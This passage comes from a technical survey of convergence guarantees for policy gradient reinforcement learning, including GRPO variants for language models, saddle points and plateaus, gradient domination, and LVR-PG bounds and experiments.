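TIC-GRPO raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, from 9.2% to 11.8% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 31.4% to 33.3% for one with 8 billion. It also did best on three other benchmarks. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the larger model's gain is about 0.6 of a problem. In the early version, Pang and Jin removed the ratios and used only gradients at the old model. This performed comparably to GRPO, which suggests that the bias from token ratios matters little when the old model is at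 most a few updates behind.

### Normalisation as a step size

Dividing by the standard deviation may still speed up training. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, explain how, for softmax policies whose preferences are linear in θ. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct answer. Let J_i be the expected reward on prompt i, p_i its success probability and X the largest norm of any prompt's feature matrix. Their central lemma bounds the curvature by the variance of the reward:

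‖∇²J_i(θ)‖ ≤ 4X²·p_i(1 − p_i).

Prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves therefore have flat objectives, on which longer steps are safe. Dividing the gradient by the variance, as the lemma seems to suggest, may be unsafe because the curvature can increase during a step. Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature stays below (5/2)X²·√(p_i(1 − p_i)) within a distance of √(p_i(1 − p_i))/X. Dividing by the standard deviation instead, with η = 2/(5X²), gives a step of at most 0.8 times that distance, so the bound holds throughout the step.

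When each step uses the exact gradient for one of n prompts, chosen at random, the smallest expected squared gradient norm for prompt i without normalisation is at most 2n(1 − p_i)X²/T, where p_i is the initial success probability. Normalisation multiplies this bound by 5/2 times the prompt's average standard deviation during the run. This lowers the bound if the average is below 0.4, which holds when success rates stay below 20% or above 80%. The rate is T^{-1}, as for gradient descent, because the analysis contains no sampling noise from the answers.

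This theorem assumes that the feature vectors of different prompts are orthogonal, so a step on one prompt does not affect any other. That rules out trade-offs like the one in the example with q = 1/3, where both prompts depend on the same parameter. If every prompt can reach its maximum independently, changing the prompts' weights does not move the stationary points. In Ge and colleagues' measurements, gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but became increasingly coupled.

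Their variant IS-GRPO does not require orthogonality. It selects each prompt with probability proportional to its standard deviation and then divides by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update is a positive multiple of ∇J, and in the example it would settle at q = 1/2. With step sizes of order T^{-1/2}, the squared gradient norm of J falls as T^{-1/2}.

The experiments support parts of this account. Reward variance correlated with a proxy for curvature at a given checkpoint (0.41), but values from different checkpoints were uncorrelated. When Ge and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, accuracy after 300 iterations was about 3 percentage points higher with normalisation on easy problems and 7 points higher on hard ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of the training problems, normalisation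 made no significant difference, but IS-GRPO still performed slightly better. These tests used the AdamW optimiser and estimated standard deviations from eight answers, and they measured accuracy rather than stationarity.

### The error from using a group mean

An exact critic would know the expected reward μ for each prompt, whereas GRPO estimates it from the group. Zhou and colleagues analyse the cost of this by writing the gradient estimate as a U-statistic, an average over pairs of samples. If Ψ_i is the sum of the scores in answer i, the estimate without the standard deviation is (G − 1)/G times the average over all pairs of

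½(r_i − r_j)(Ψ_i − Ψ_j).

A classical decomposition splits the average over pairs into the exact-critic estimate, (1/G)Σ(r_i − μ)Ψ_i, and a remainder of order 1/G. The error of the exact-critic estimate is of order G^{-1/2}, so the remainder is negligible in large groups. For a prompt with success probability 1/2 and a small gradient, the remainder increases the variance by a fraction of about 1/(G − 1), or 14% for eight answers and 1.6% for 64.

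Zhou and colleagues prove that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an algorithm with an exact critic and optimal within a broad class of policy gradient methods. They also derive a best group size that depends on the data and the model's architecture but not on the number of iterations. These results concern the size of the error and the gap to the best return. They do not change the exponent of the stationarity rate, because sampling noise remains even with an exact critic.

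### Online alignment and federated training

In online alignment, the model generates pairs of answers during training, and an annotator chooses the better one. The SAIL algorithm maximises

E[log σ(β·log(π_θ(y_w)/π_0(y_w)) − β·log(π_θ(y_l)/π_0(y_l)))],

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the other one, π_0 the initial model and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^{−u}). Here θ affects both the answers and the quantity inside the average, so the gradient has an additional term that ordinary policy gradients lack.

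Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* that projected stochastic gradient ascent finds an ε-stationary point of the SAIL objective with O(ε^{-2}) samples, for general differentiable policies. This matches the rate of stochastic gradient descent if ε bounds the squared norm of the gradient mapping. If ε bounds the norm itself, the rate would be faster than the ε^{-4} lower bound allows for noisy gradients without further structure. Their comparison with an earlier ε^{-3} result is therefore meaningful only if both results use the same convention. The guarantee applies to SAIL's surrogate objective, which replaces a two-level problem of learning a reward and optimising the policy.

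Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FGRPO*, combine GRPO with federated training. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own prompts, and the server gives more weight to clients whose recent rewards have improved most relative to their own history. The bound on the average squared gradient norm has terms that vanish at least as fast as T^{-1/2}, and also the floor

(4c_max²/c_min²)·exp(2h_max/τ_min)·(κ² + σ²/E).

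Here κ measures how much the clients' gradients differ, σ² is the gradient variance and E is the number of local steps. The constants c_min and c_max bound how much the server's Adam-style update rescales coordinates, h_max bounds the improvement scores and τ_min is the lowest temperature used to turn scores into weights. Even with identical clients (κ = 0), σ = 1, E = 10 and every other factor at its minimum, the floor is 0.4, which corresponds to a gradient norm of 0.63. With τ_min = 1.5, as in the experiments, and scores of up to 3, the exponential factor alone is about 55.

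FedSVRPG-M and Fast-FedPG avoid such a floor by other means, so differences between clients need not produce one. In Chen and colleagues' tests with five clients, FGRPO had the highest overall accuracy for all four models on both datasets, leading by 0.7 to 3 percentage points on the general reasoning set. The theorem does not explain this advantage, because unequal weights only increase its floor.

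### Penalties, surrogates and unchecked assumptions

A KL penalty need not prevent the gradient of the penalised objective J − β·KL from reaching zero, but it does leave a gradient in the true reward J. At a stationary point of the penalised objective, ∇J = β∇KL. For example, suppose a model chooses once between two options with rewards 1 and 0, the reference model chooses each with probability 1/2, and β = 0.5. The penalised optimum chooses the better option with probability 0.88, where ∇J is 0.105. More training does not reduce this gradient, but a smaller β can.

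Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, study GRPO with several reward components. They say the KL term in their bound raises a convergence floor, but the term as written is 2βR_max²/√T, which goes to zero as T grows. Its derivation is also doubtful, because it bounds the gradient of the KL penalty by βR_max, and halving all the rewards would halve that bound without changing the penalty.

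Their theorem assumes that the GRPO objective is smooth and that its gradient estimate is unbiased. The clipped objective has kinks where the ratios reach their limits, so it need not be smooth. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly assume unbiased gradients and bounded variance in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, which gives a T^{-1/2} bound for GRPO with a reward for concise answers. Under these assumptions, both results largely restate the theorem for stochastic gradient descent.

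Pang and Jin derive more from the structure of the policy, but they still require a single L_S for all parameter values. The earlier example of a preference θ_1θ_2 already violates this kind of condition, and a large network multiplies many layers of parameters. A bound over only the region that training visits might be enough, but none of these papers proves one for a full language model.

The table separates guarantees for the true expected reward from those for other objectives. Rates are for the squared gradient norm after T updates or rounds.

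| Method | Objective | Rate | What remains as T grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIC-GRPO | True expected reward | T^{-1/2} | Nothing |
| GRPO with division by answer length | True expected reward | T^{-1/2} | Term from varying answer lengths |
| Normalised GRPO, exact gradients, orthogonal prompts | True reward on each prompt | T^{-1} | Nothing |
| IS-GRPO, exact gradients for each prompt | True expected reward | T^{-1/2} | Nothing |
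| SAIL | Preference surrogate | T^{-1/2} in the squared-norm reading | Nothing |
| GRPO with several rewards | Clipped, penalised surrogate | T^{-1/2} | Nothing |
| FGRPO | Average of the clients' GRPO objectives | T^{-1/2} | Client differences and gradient noise |

None of these analyses obtains the T^{-2/3} rate. Paczolay and colleagues mention language models as a possible application of faster policy gradient methods, and *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026) applies STORM to actor-critic methods. A recursive method would need the whole-answer ratio to compute the difference between the gradients of two successive models on the same answer. TIC-GRPO already computes this ratio, but uses it to reuse answers.

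Adding that subtraction would require computing a second gradient for each answer and controlling the importance weights over very long sequences. If the squared ratio averages 1.01 per token, the mean square of the uncapped weight for a 1,000-token answer is about 21,000. A cap or defensive sampling would limit the weights, but that alone does not give the faster rate.

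## What a small gradient can miss: saddle points and plateaus

A policy can be an ε-FOSP and still be almost the worst possible. It may be at a saddle point or on a plateau, a wide region where the expected return is low and nearly constant. Second derivatives help an algorithm leave most saddle points but help little on a plateau.

### A nearly worst policy that passes the test

In the earlier choice between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, the agent picks the good action with probability q = 1/(1 + e^{−θ}), so its expected return is q and the gradient is q(1 − q). The gradient is about 0.0066 at both θ = 5 and θ = −5, so both policies are ε-FOSPs for ε = 0.01. But the expected return is about 0.993 at θ = 5 and 0.0067 at θ = −5.

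No finite θ is exactly stationary here, and the gradient always points towards the good action. But progress slows exponentially as the starting point moves left. The table shows how long exact gradient ascent with step size 1 takes to reach θ = 0, where the agent picks each action half the time.

| Starting θ | Gradient | Gradient steps to θ = 0 | Natural gradient steps | Average trials per reward |
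|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0066 | 160 | 5 | 149 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 10 | 22,000 |
| −15 | 0.0000003 | 3.3 million | 15 | 3.3 million |

The natural policy gradient divides the gradient by the Fisher information, which is the mean square of the score. In this example both equal q(1 − q), so every step has length 1. For softmax policies with one parameter per state and action, Agarwal and colleagues prove that this method comes within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) iterations, however many states there are.

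That result assumes exact gradients. An agent that learns from trajectories must first try the good action, whichever update it uses. At θ = −5, a batch of 100 trajectories contains no reward about half the time, and the estimated gradient is then exactly zero.

### When the gradient favours the wrong action

For a softmax policy with one parameter per state and action, the gradient is

∂J/∂θ_{s,a} = d(s)·π_θ(a | s)·A(s, a)/(1 − γ).

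Here d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s. The advantage A(s, a) is the gain in expected return from taking action a once in s instead of following the policy. A small gradient means that these products are small, but a product can be small even when the advantage is large, because the policy rarely takes the action or rarely visits the state. In the bandit at θ = −5, the good action has an advantage of 0.993 and a probability of 0.0067.

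With three actions, the gradient can also point towards the wrong one. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) uses the earlier bandit with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starts the policy from probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The first two actions have similar advantages, 0.851 and 0.751, but the second is five times as likely, so its parameter grows 4.4 times as fast. The policy moves towards the second action, and ordinary policy gradient took over 7,000 iterations to escape.

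The third action helps keep the policy there. When the action probabilities are 0.005, 0.99 and 0.005, the gradient norm is 0.005. The third action keeps the average reward slightly below 0.9, which gives the second action a positive advantage. The second action's parameter therefore still grows almost seven times as fast as the best action's. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this sensitivity to the starting point a "gravity well".

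Mei and Osband's remedy weights each action's term in the gradient by a sigmoid function of its advantage times −log π(a), so rare bad actions contribute almost nothing. In the limit where the update ignores all actions with negative advantages, they bound the time to escape from a likely but inferior action j by

(4K/(gu))·ln(π(j)/π(best)).

K is the number of actions, g is the difference in reward between the best action and j, and u is the initial probability of choosing anything other than j. The logarithm replaces a potentially exponential time, but the factor 1/u remains. In the two-action bandit at θ = −5, 1/u equals 149, and the new update is no faster than the ordinary gradient because there is no third action to slow the agent down.

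Mei and Osband also construct a problem with shared parameters in which their update can stop at a suboptimal policy. But in tests with a neural network that chose labels for handwritten digits, the update recovered from bad starting points faster than ordinary policy gradient.

### Long horizons, exploration and starting states

Plateaus become much flatter when the reward is many steps away. Agarwal and colleagues consider a row of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end and a discount factor γ = H/(H + 1). In each state, one action moves the agent a step forward and three move it a step back, and the policy's parameters are the action probabilities. If the forward action has a probability below 1/4 everywhere, the agent retreats more than three times as often as it advances, so its chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with H.

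For large H, the gradient norm is at most (1/3)^{H/4}. With H = 1,000, this bound is less than 10^{-119}, even though the return is at least 125 below the best possible. The same bound applies to the Hessian, so the second derivatives are no more informative than the gradient.

Exploration methods such as E³ and R-max need only polynomially many samples on the chain, because they steer the agent towards states it has seldom visited. A policy gradient agent explores only as far as its random actions take it, and if it never reaches a state with a reward, its gradient is zero.

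Varying the starting state can make up for poor exploration. If training episodes start equally often in each of the 1,002 states, some start next to the reward. The agent can learn the right action there, then in the state before, and so on back to the beginning. This requires a simulator or some other way to place the agent in those states.

The distribution mismatch coefficient measures how well the starting states cover those an optimal policy visits. It is the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time an optimal policy spends in a state to the probability of starting there. In the chain, the coefficient is infinite if every episode starts at the near end, and at most 1,002 if the starting state is chosen uniformly at random.

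Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients eventually reaches the best return if every state has a positive starting probability. They conjectured that it could take exponentially long. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved that it can take even longer. They construct problems with at most three actions per state in which the method needs at least

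(c_1/η)·|S|^{2^{c_2/(1−γ)}}

iterations to bring the average return within 0.07 of the optimum. Here |S| is the number of states and c_1 and c_2 are positive constants. The agent has exact gradients, uniform starting states and a policy that initially chooses all actions equally often. The theorem covers step sizes η below (1−γ)²/5, values of γ above 0.96 and state spaces of size at least of order (1−γ)^{-6}.

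In these problems, the eventual best action in one state becomes best only after the agent has learned to act well in earlier states of a chain. Until then, actions with immediate rewards of about 0.5 are better, so the gradient correctly lowers that action's probability. By the time the agent acts well in the earlier states, this probability is so small that it takes far longer to recover.

If one state takes t iterations, the state two places later takes at least on the order of t^1.5. Ignoring constants, when t is 1,000, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion iterations.

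An earlier bound by Mei and colleagues grows only in proportion to the inverse of the target accuracy. But it also contains the inverse square of the smallest probability the policy gives to an optimal action during the run, and that probability becomes extremely small in these problems.

The rates for finding an ε-FOSP still hold. By the descent inequality, at most 4/((1−γ)ηε²) steps start from a policy with gradient norm above ε, so the agent is at an ε-FOSP for almost all of its very long run.

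### Second-order stationary points

A stricter criterion also limits the curvature. When maximising J, a point θ is an (ε, √(χε))-second-order stationary point if

‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ε and λ_max(∇²J(θ)) ≤ √(χε),

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue and χ is the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian. The two limits are on the same scale. Over a distance of √(ε/χ), a slope of ε and a curvature of √(χε) both change J by an amount of order ε^{3/2}/√χ.

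For small enough ε, this test rejects any strict saddle, a saddle point where J curves upwards in at least one direction. Exact gradient ascent can still get stuck at one. On (x² − y²)/2, a run that starts with x = 0 converges to the saddle at the origin. But any deviation in x grows by a factor of 1 + η at every step. With a step size of η = 0.1, a deviation of one millionth grows to 1 after 145 steps, so a little noise in x is enough for the run to escape.

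*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2019) uses this effect. Its algorithm periodically takes a larger step, which amplifies the noise along upward-curving directions. The algorithm finds a second-order stationary point in about ε^{-9} steps, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof requires noise in every direction, so it assumes that the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, the average of ψψᵀ for scores ψ, stay above a fixed positive number. All rewards must also have the same sign and stay away from zero, because a return of zero gives a gradient estimate of zero. Adding a constant to every reward can achieve this without changing which policies are optimal. This shift also increases the variance of the estimate, so the algorithm subtracts a baseline. In experiments with a pendulum, shifting the rewards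 helped the agent avoid poor saddle points.

*Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* (Yang, Zheng and Pan, 2020) states a bound of order ε^{-9/2} for REINFORCE with a step size of order ε². Where the gradient is large, the usual descent argument guarantees progress. Near a strict saddle, noise raises the expected return by an amount of order η²√ε within a limited number of steps. A policy close enough to a local maximum stays nearby for a long time with high probability.

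Dividing the range of J by η²√ε gives a total on the order of ε^{-9/2} steps, but the proof sketch seems to count each escape from a saddle as a single step. According to the paper, an escape can take on the order of ε^{-1/2} steps, which would raise the total to ε^{-5}. However, the paper's formula for the length of an escape gives ε^{-3/2} at this step size, which would make the total ε^{-6}.

### Using curvature directly

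An algorithm that estimates the Hessian does not have to wait for noise to push it off a saddle. Sun, Zhang and Yang (2025), in *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization*, minimise −J. With a gradient estimate g and a Hessian estimate B, each update is the vector h that minimises

⟨g, h⟩ + ½⟨h, Bh⟩ + (M/6)‖h‖³.

The cubic term keeps the step from becoming too long. At a saddle where g = 0 and the lowest curvature is −κ, a gradient step has length zero, but this update has length 2κ/M and lowers the expression by 2κ³/(3M²). When κ is of order √ε, the decrease is of order ε^{3/2}, so on the order of ε^{-3/2} updates are enough.

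Estimating each gradient from scratch would take about ε^{-2} trajectories per update, or ε^{-7/2} in total, the same order as earlier cubic methods. Sun and colleagues draw a batch this large only once every ε^{-1/2} updates. In between, they estimate changes in the gradient from Hessian-vector products, as HAPG does. This reduces the total to ε^{-3}, up to logarithmic factors, and requires no importance weights. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and uniform bounds on the score and its first two derivatives. Softmax policies with bounded features satisfy these conditions, but Gaussian policies do not.

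In a test on Cartpole with eight parameters and 50,000 samples, a method with variance reduction had an average return 0.25 to 0.5 higher than a cubic method without it. The test compared estimated returns because gradient norms and Hessian eigenvalues were too hard to compute precisely.

The table omits logarithmic factors from the stated bounds. All three results assume bounded rewards and bounded scores, along with either a Lipschitz Hessian or conditions that imply one.

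| Method | Stated complexity | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Periodically enlarged steps | ε^{-9} | Rewards of one sign, Fisher eigenvalues bounded away from zero |
| REINFORCE, 2020 analysis | ε^{-9/2} | Positive rewards, the same Fisher condition, no plateaus |
| Variance-reduced cubic Newton | ε^{-3} | None |

### Plateaus and poor local optima remain

In the two-action bandit, θ = −5 also passes the second-order test. The second derivative there is 0.0066, and with χ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01 the test allows values up to 0.035. With a smaller ε, the same problem occurs at a more negative θ. The assumptions of Sun and colleagues hold for this bandit, so their theorem allows the algorithm to return θ = −5.

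Yang and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They require every θ to have a gradient norm of at least ε, an upward curvature of at least √(χε), or a nearby local maximum around which J is strongly concave. The policy at θ = −5 has none of these. The Fisher information condition also fails, because q(1 − q) can be arbitrarily close to zero. It fails for every softmax policy with a separate parameter for each action, because adding the same number to all of a state's parameters leaves the policy unchanged.

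A poor local maximum passes the second-order test even when ε is zero. Suppose an agent's action a has a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the reward is

½exp(−(a + 5)²/2) + exp(−(a − 5)²/2).

The expected return has one peak of height 0.35 near θ = −5 and another of height 0.71 near θ = 5. At the lower peak the gradient is zero and the curvature is about −0.18, so every small change of θ makes the policy worse. The higher peak contributes only about 5 × 10^{-11} to the gradient at θ = −5. Ruling out suboptimal peaks requires assumptions about the decision problem and the policy class, such as the structural conditions that Bhandari and Russo (2019) identify in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*.

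## When a small gradient implies a near-optimal policy

Gradient domination bounds a policy's lost return, which is the difference between the best possible return J* and the policy's own:

J* − J(θ) ≤ κ‖∇J(θ)‖ + b.

In the strong form, b = 0, so every stationary point is a global maximum. In the weak form, b > 0, so a stationary point can be suboptimal by up to b, for example because the policy class is too limited. The constants in either form can be enormous, and the guarantee is then of little use.

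### From gradient norm to lost return

The bound is linear in the gradient norm, so an ε-FOSP in expectation has an average loss of at most κε + b. If κ = 50 and b = 0, a gradient norm of 0.01 guarantees a loss of at most 0.5. With b = 0, guaranteeing a loss of at most δ requires ε = δ/κ, so the number of trajectories grows from ε^{-4} to κ⁴δ^{-4} when written in terms of δ. For κ = 50, the factor κ⁴ is about 6 million.

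In the two-action bandit, the lost return is 1 − q and the gradient is q(1 − q), so κ must be at least 1/q. This lower bound is about 149 at θ = −5 and 22,000 at θ = −10, and no finite κ works for every θ. In the earlier example with two peaks, the policy at the lower peak loses 0.35 and has a gradient of almost zero, so b must be at least 0.35 whatever κ is.

### Tabular policies

For a softmax policy with one parameter per state and action, the condition follows from an exact formula. Let d*(s) and d(s) be the discounted shares of time that an optimal policy and the current policy spend in state s, and let a*(s) be the optimal action there. The lost return is the average advantage of the optimal actions over the states that the optimal policy visits:

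J* − J(θ) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_s d*(s)·A(s, a*(s)).

Substituting the earlier formula for the partial derivatives of J gives

J* − J(θ) = Σ_s [d*(s)/d(s)]·[1/π_θ(a*(s) | s)]·∂J/∂θ_{s,a*(s)}.

Strong domination holds at θ with κ = √|S|·m/p_min, where m is the largest ratio d*(s)/d(s) and p_min is the smallest probability of an optimal action. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* uses this lemma, which is due to Mei, Xiao and colleagues.

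If the starting state is drawn uniformly, m is at most |S|/(1−γ). With 1,000 states, γ = 0.99 and four equally likely actions, the formula's upper bound on κ is then about 13 million. Nobody can compute m or p_min in advance, because both depend on the unknown optimal policy.

p_min also changes during training. The actor-critic paper notes that starting from θ = 0 keeps it positive, but it can still become extremely small. The problems of Li, Wei and colleagues, in which softmax policy gradient takes longer than exponential time, also start with equal action probabilities.

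Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove a similar result for a starting policy that is already good, as a pretrained language model might be. In their single-prompt example, the starting model gives an optimal answer with probability at least 1/6. Exact gradient ascent steadily raises the expected reward, but while it does so the probability of an optimal answer falls to exp(−Θ(1/√δ)), where δ is the target gap from the optimal return. The number of steps needed to reach that target grows at least in proportion to the inverse of this probability.

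A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy has little effect until the probability is already exponentially small. Huang and colleagues solve this by repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest policy. Each stage can then use a strong penalty, and the small improvements still lead to the optimum. They prove this for softmax policies with fixed features.

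### Non-degenerate Fisher information

For more general policies, most papers assume that every eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix F(θ) is at least some μ_F > 0, so changing the parameters in any direction changes the policy's behaviour. They also assume that a linear function of the score ψ can approximate the advantage. The least-squares fit is A(s, a) ≈ (1−γ)u·ψ, with u = F(θ)^{-1}∇J(θ).

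As before, averaging the advantage over the optimal policy's states and actions gives the lost return. The fitted part of the advantage contributes at most C‖u‖ ≤ (C/μ_F)‖∇J(θ)‖, where C bounds the norm of every score, so κ = C/μ_F. The rest is the approximation error. If its mean square under the optimal policy's distribution is at most ε_bias, it contributes at most b = √ε_bias/(1−γ).

In the bandit, u = 1 and the fit is exact, so b = 0. The Fisher information is q(1 − q), which gives κ = 150 at θ = −5, close to the true value of 149. But no positive μ_F is a lower bound on the Fisher information for all θ.

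Gaussian policies with a fixed covariance have non-degenerate Fisher information if their features are linearly independent on the states they visit. However, their scores are unbounded, so C is infinite. A Cauchy policy with an adjustable centre and fixed width w meets both conditions. Its score is at most 1/w and its Fisher information is 1/(2w²), so κ is 2w. Such a policy can still have poor local maxima when the reward has several peaks, so b must be large enough to account for how far these maxima fall short of the optimum.

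C can be calculated from the policy's formula. F(θ) can be estimated from sampled scores, but only at policies that have been tried. The approximation error under the optimal policy cannot be measured without knowing that policy. Cesani and colleagues therefore measure the error under the current policy, which can be done using that policy's trajectories. This multiplies b by the largest ratio between the state-action frequencies of the optimal policy and any other policy in the class. This ratio is also unknown, and it is infinite for two Gaussian policies with equal variances and different means.

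There is a more basic problem when the parameters are unconstrained and the rewards bounded. Let J_min be the greatest lower bound on the return. A gradient step downhill cannot take J below J_min, so the descent inequality gives

‖∇J(θ)‖² ≤ 2L(J(θ) − J_min).

The gradient therefore approaches zero as a policy's return approaches J_min. If domination holds at all such policies with a finite κ, b must be at least J* − J_min, which is the whole range of J. Every policy then meets the guarantee that its loss is at most b.

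This applies to the theorems of Fatkhullin and colleagues and to Cesani and colleagues' result for non-degenerate Fisher information, since both assume the conditions hold for every θ. Their rates are informative only if training stays in a region with better constants, which would need a separate proof, or if a constraint excludes the plateaus. In the bandit, for example, restricting θ to between −5 and 5 gives b = 0 and κ of about 150, with the gradient mapping replacing the gradient. Cesani and colleagues' main theorem allows such constraints.

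### Why the return converges faster than the gradient

If domination holds with useful constants, finding an ε-FOSP first and converting it to a bound on the return is wasteful. Take b = 0 and exact gradients, and let r_t be the lost return after t steps of size 1/L. The descent inequality and domination give

r_{t+1} ≤ r_t − ‖∇J(θ_t)‖²/(2L) ≤ r_t − r_t²/(2Lκ²).

Therefore 1/r_t grows by at least 1/(2Lκ²) per step, so r_T ≤ 2Lκ²/T. When L = Δ = 1 and κ = 2, 800 steps are enough to reach a target of δ = 0.01. The conversion would require a gradient norm of 0.005 and therefore 80,000 steps.

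The stationarity proof allows the objective to improve by the full initial gap Δ while the gradient is just above the target. Under domination, a policy with a small gradient has little left to gain. While the loss falls from 2δ to δ, the total improvement is only δ, and the earlier halvings take fewer steps. Replacing Δ by δ and ε by δ/κ in the earlier complexities therefore gives the right orders:

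- exact gradients: LΔ/ε² becomes Lκ²/δ;
- stochastic gradient descent: LΔσ²/ε⁴ becomes Lκ⁴σ²/δ³;
- recursive variance reduction: L̄Δσ/ε³ becomes L̄κ³σ/δ².

With noisy gradients, the expected loss obeys

r_{t+1} ≤ r_t − ηr_t²/(2κ²) + Lη²σ²/2.

The optimality gap falls until the last two terms of the recursion balance, at κσ√(Lη), and then stays near or below that level. A target level of δ requires η = δ²/(Lκ²σ²), and reaching it takes on the order of κ²/(ηδ) = Lκ⁴σ²/δ³ steps, up to a logarithmic factor. The recursion bounds the loss at each step, so the result applies to the last iterate, unlike most stationarity guarantees.

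*Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2026) proves that no algorithm can improve on the first two orders if it uses only exact gradients or only gradient estimates with bounded variance. The paper's general condition bounds the loss by a multiple of ‖∇J‖^α, and here α = 1. Getting below δ^{-3} therefore requires extra information, such as gradients of the same sample at two points.

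The table compares published exponents, leaving out logarithms and the fixed error b.

| Method | ε-FOSP | Return within δ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla policy gradient | ε^{-4} | δ^{-3} |
| N-PG-IGT | ε^{-3.5} | δ^{-2.5} |
| SRVR-PG, 2020 analysis of the return | ε^{-3} | δ^{-3} |
| HARPG | ε^{-3} | δ^{-2} |
| Defensive PAGE | ε^{-3} | δ^{-2} |

N-PG-IGT, the extrapolation method, ranks behind SRVR-PG in the first column but ahead of it in the second. Its proof applies gradient domination inside the recursion, which improves the bound by a full power of ε from the first column to the second. The 2020 analysis of SRVR-PG gives no such improvement, so the change in ranking partly reflects which proofs exist. In the last row, a later result for a method similar to SRVR-PG puts variance reduction ahead again.

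### LVR-PG

That result is from October 2026, when Cesani and colleagues published LVR-PG, a family of algorithms that includes defensive versions of PAGE and STORM. With probability p, an update estimates the gradient from N new trajectories. Otherwise, it draws B trajectories from an equal mixture of the last two policies and applies the STORM formula with momentum weight a. Setting a = 0 gives PAGE, and setting p = 0 gives STORM.

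The squared error of the gradient estimate shrinks by a fraction λ = 1 − (1−p)(1−a)² per update, apart from fresh noise and the effect of movement. The proof follows the potential

Φ = (lost return − b) + (3η/(2λ))·(mean squared error).

If the return makes up at least half of Φ, domination lowers Φ by at least ηΦ²/(32κ²). If the error makes up at least half, Φ falls by at least λΦ/4. The number of updates needed is therefore at most about

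max{32κ²/(ηδ), 4/λ}·ln(2Φ_0/δ),

as long as the fresh noise is small enough for Φ to stay below δ once it gets there. The theorem sets η to order Bδ and N to order δ^{-2}. Both p and a are at most of order Bδ², and at least one of them must be of that order. Both terms in the maximum are then of order 1/(Bδ²), and an update uses on the order of B trajectories on average. The last policy comes within b + δ of the best return after

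Õ(κ³R_max²/((1−γ)⁴δ²))

trajectories. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, uniformly bounded scores that change gradually in mean square, and weak domination. It needs no bound on the variance of ordinary importance weights and no condition on second derivatives of the return.

The factor κ³ matters as much as the exponent of δ. For the bandit restricted to θ between −5 and 5, κ³ is over 3 million.

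### The matching lower bound

Cesani and colleagues' lower bound uses two nearly identical decision processes. The agent receives R_max at every step until it falls into a state without rewards. One of two actions makes it slightly more likely to keep receiving rewards, and the better action differs between the two processes. The policy's only parameter is the probability of the first action, which must lie between 1/4 and 3/4. Strong domination then holds with κ = 4/3, so the difficulty does not come from bad stationary points.

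The proof sets the difference in survival probability to 128δ(1−γ)²/R_max, so that favouring the wrong action costs at least 4δ. An algorithm with an expected loss of at most δ can do this in at most a quarter of its runs, so it has to tell the two processes apart. Each trajectory provides very little information for that, and the expected number of trajectories must be at least

R_max²/(262,144·(1−γ)²δ²)

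on one of the two processes. For γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.01, that is 381 trajectories.

The two bounds scale with the same power of δ, up to logarithmic factors. But the upper bound is larger by a factor of (1−γ)^{-2}, or 10,000 for γ = 0.99, even before counting numerical constants. The lower bound also doesn't show whether the factor κ³ is necessary.

### Experiments with LVR-PG

Cesani and colleagues compared several versions of LVR-PG with GPOMDP and N-PG-IGT on four control tasks, with five runs each. The table shows the normalised area under the learning curve, with standard errors. This area is larger when a method reaches a high return early.

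| Task | GPOMDP | N-PG-IGT | Defensive PAGE | Defensive STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 396 ± 35 | 380 ± 39 | 417 ± 38 | 482 ± 8 |
| Swimmer | 24 ± 6 | 26 ± 1 | 26 ± 5 | 41 ± 8 |
| HalfCheetah | 13 ± 30 | 88 ± 23 | 24 ± 33 | 106 ± 52 |
| Hopper | 202 ± 22 | 369 ± 24 | 234 ± 28 | 370 ± 90 |

Defensive STORM has the highest average of these methods on every task, but its lead over N-PG-IGT on the last two is well within the standard errors.

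The theorem calls for a very small a, but the best results came with a = 0.9, which kept only a tenth of the old estimate's correction. On Cartpole, a = 0.1 without fresh batches failed to solve the task, and a = 0.01 with p = 0.05 scored 12.7. The experiments also departed from the theorem by using the Adam optimiser, episodes of fixed length and, on the continuous tasks, Gaussian policies, whose score functions are unbounded. The tests therefore support defensive STORM as a practical method more than they support the mechanism behind the δ^{-2} bound.

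### Second derivatives and natural gradients

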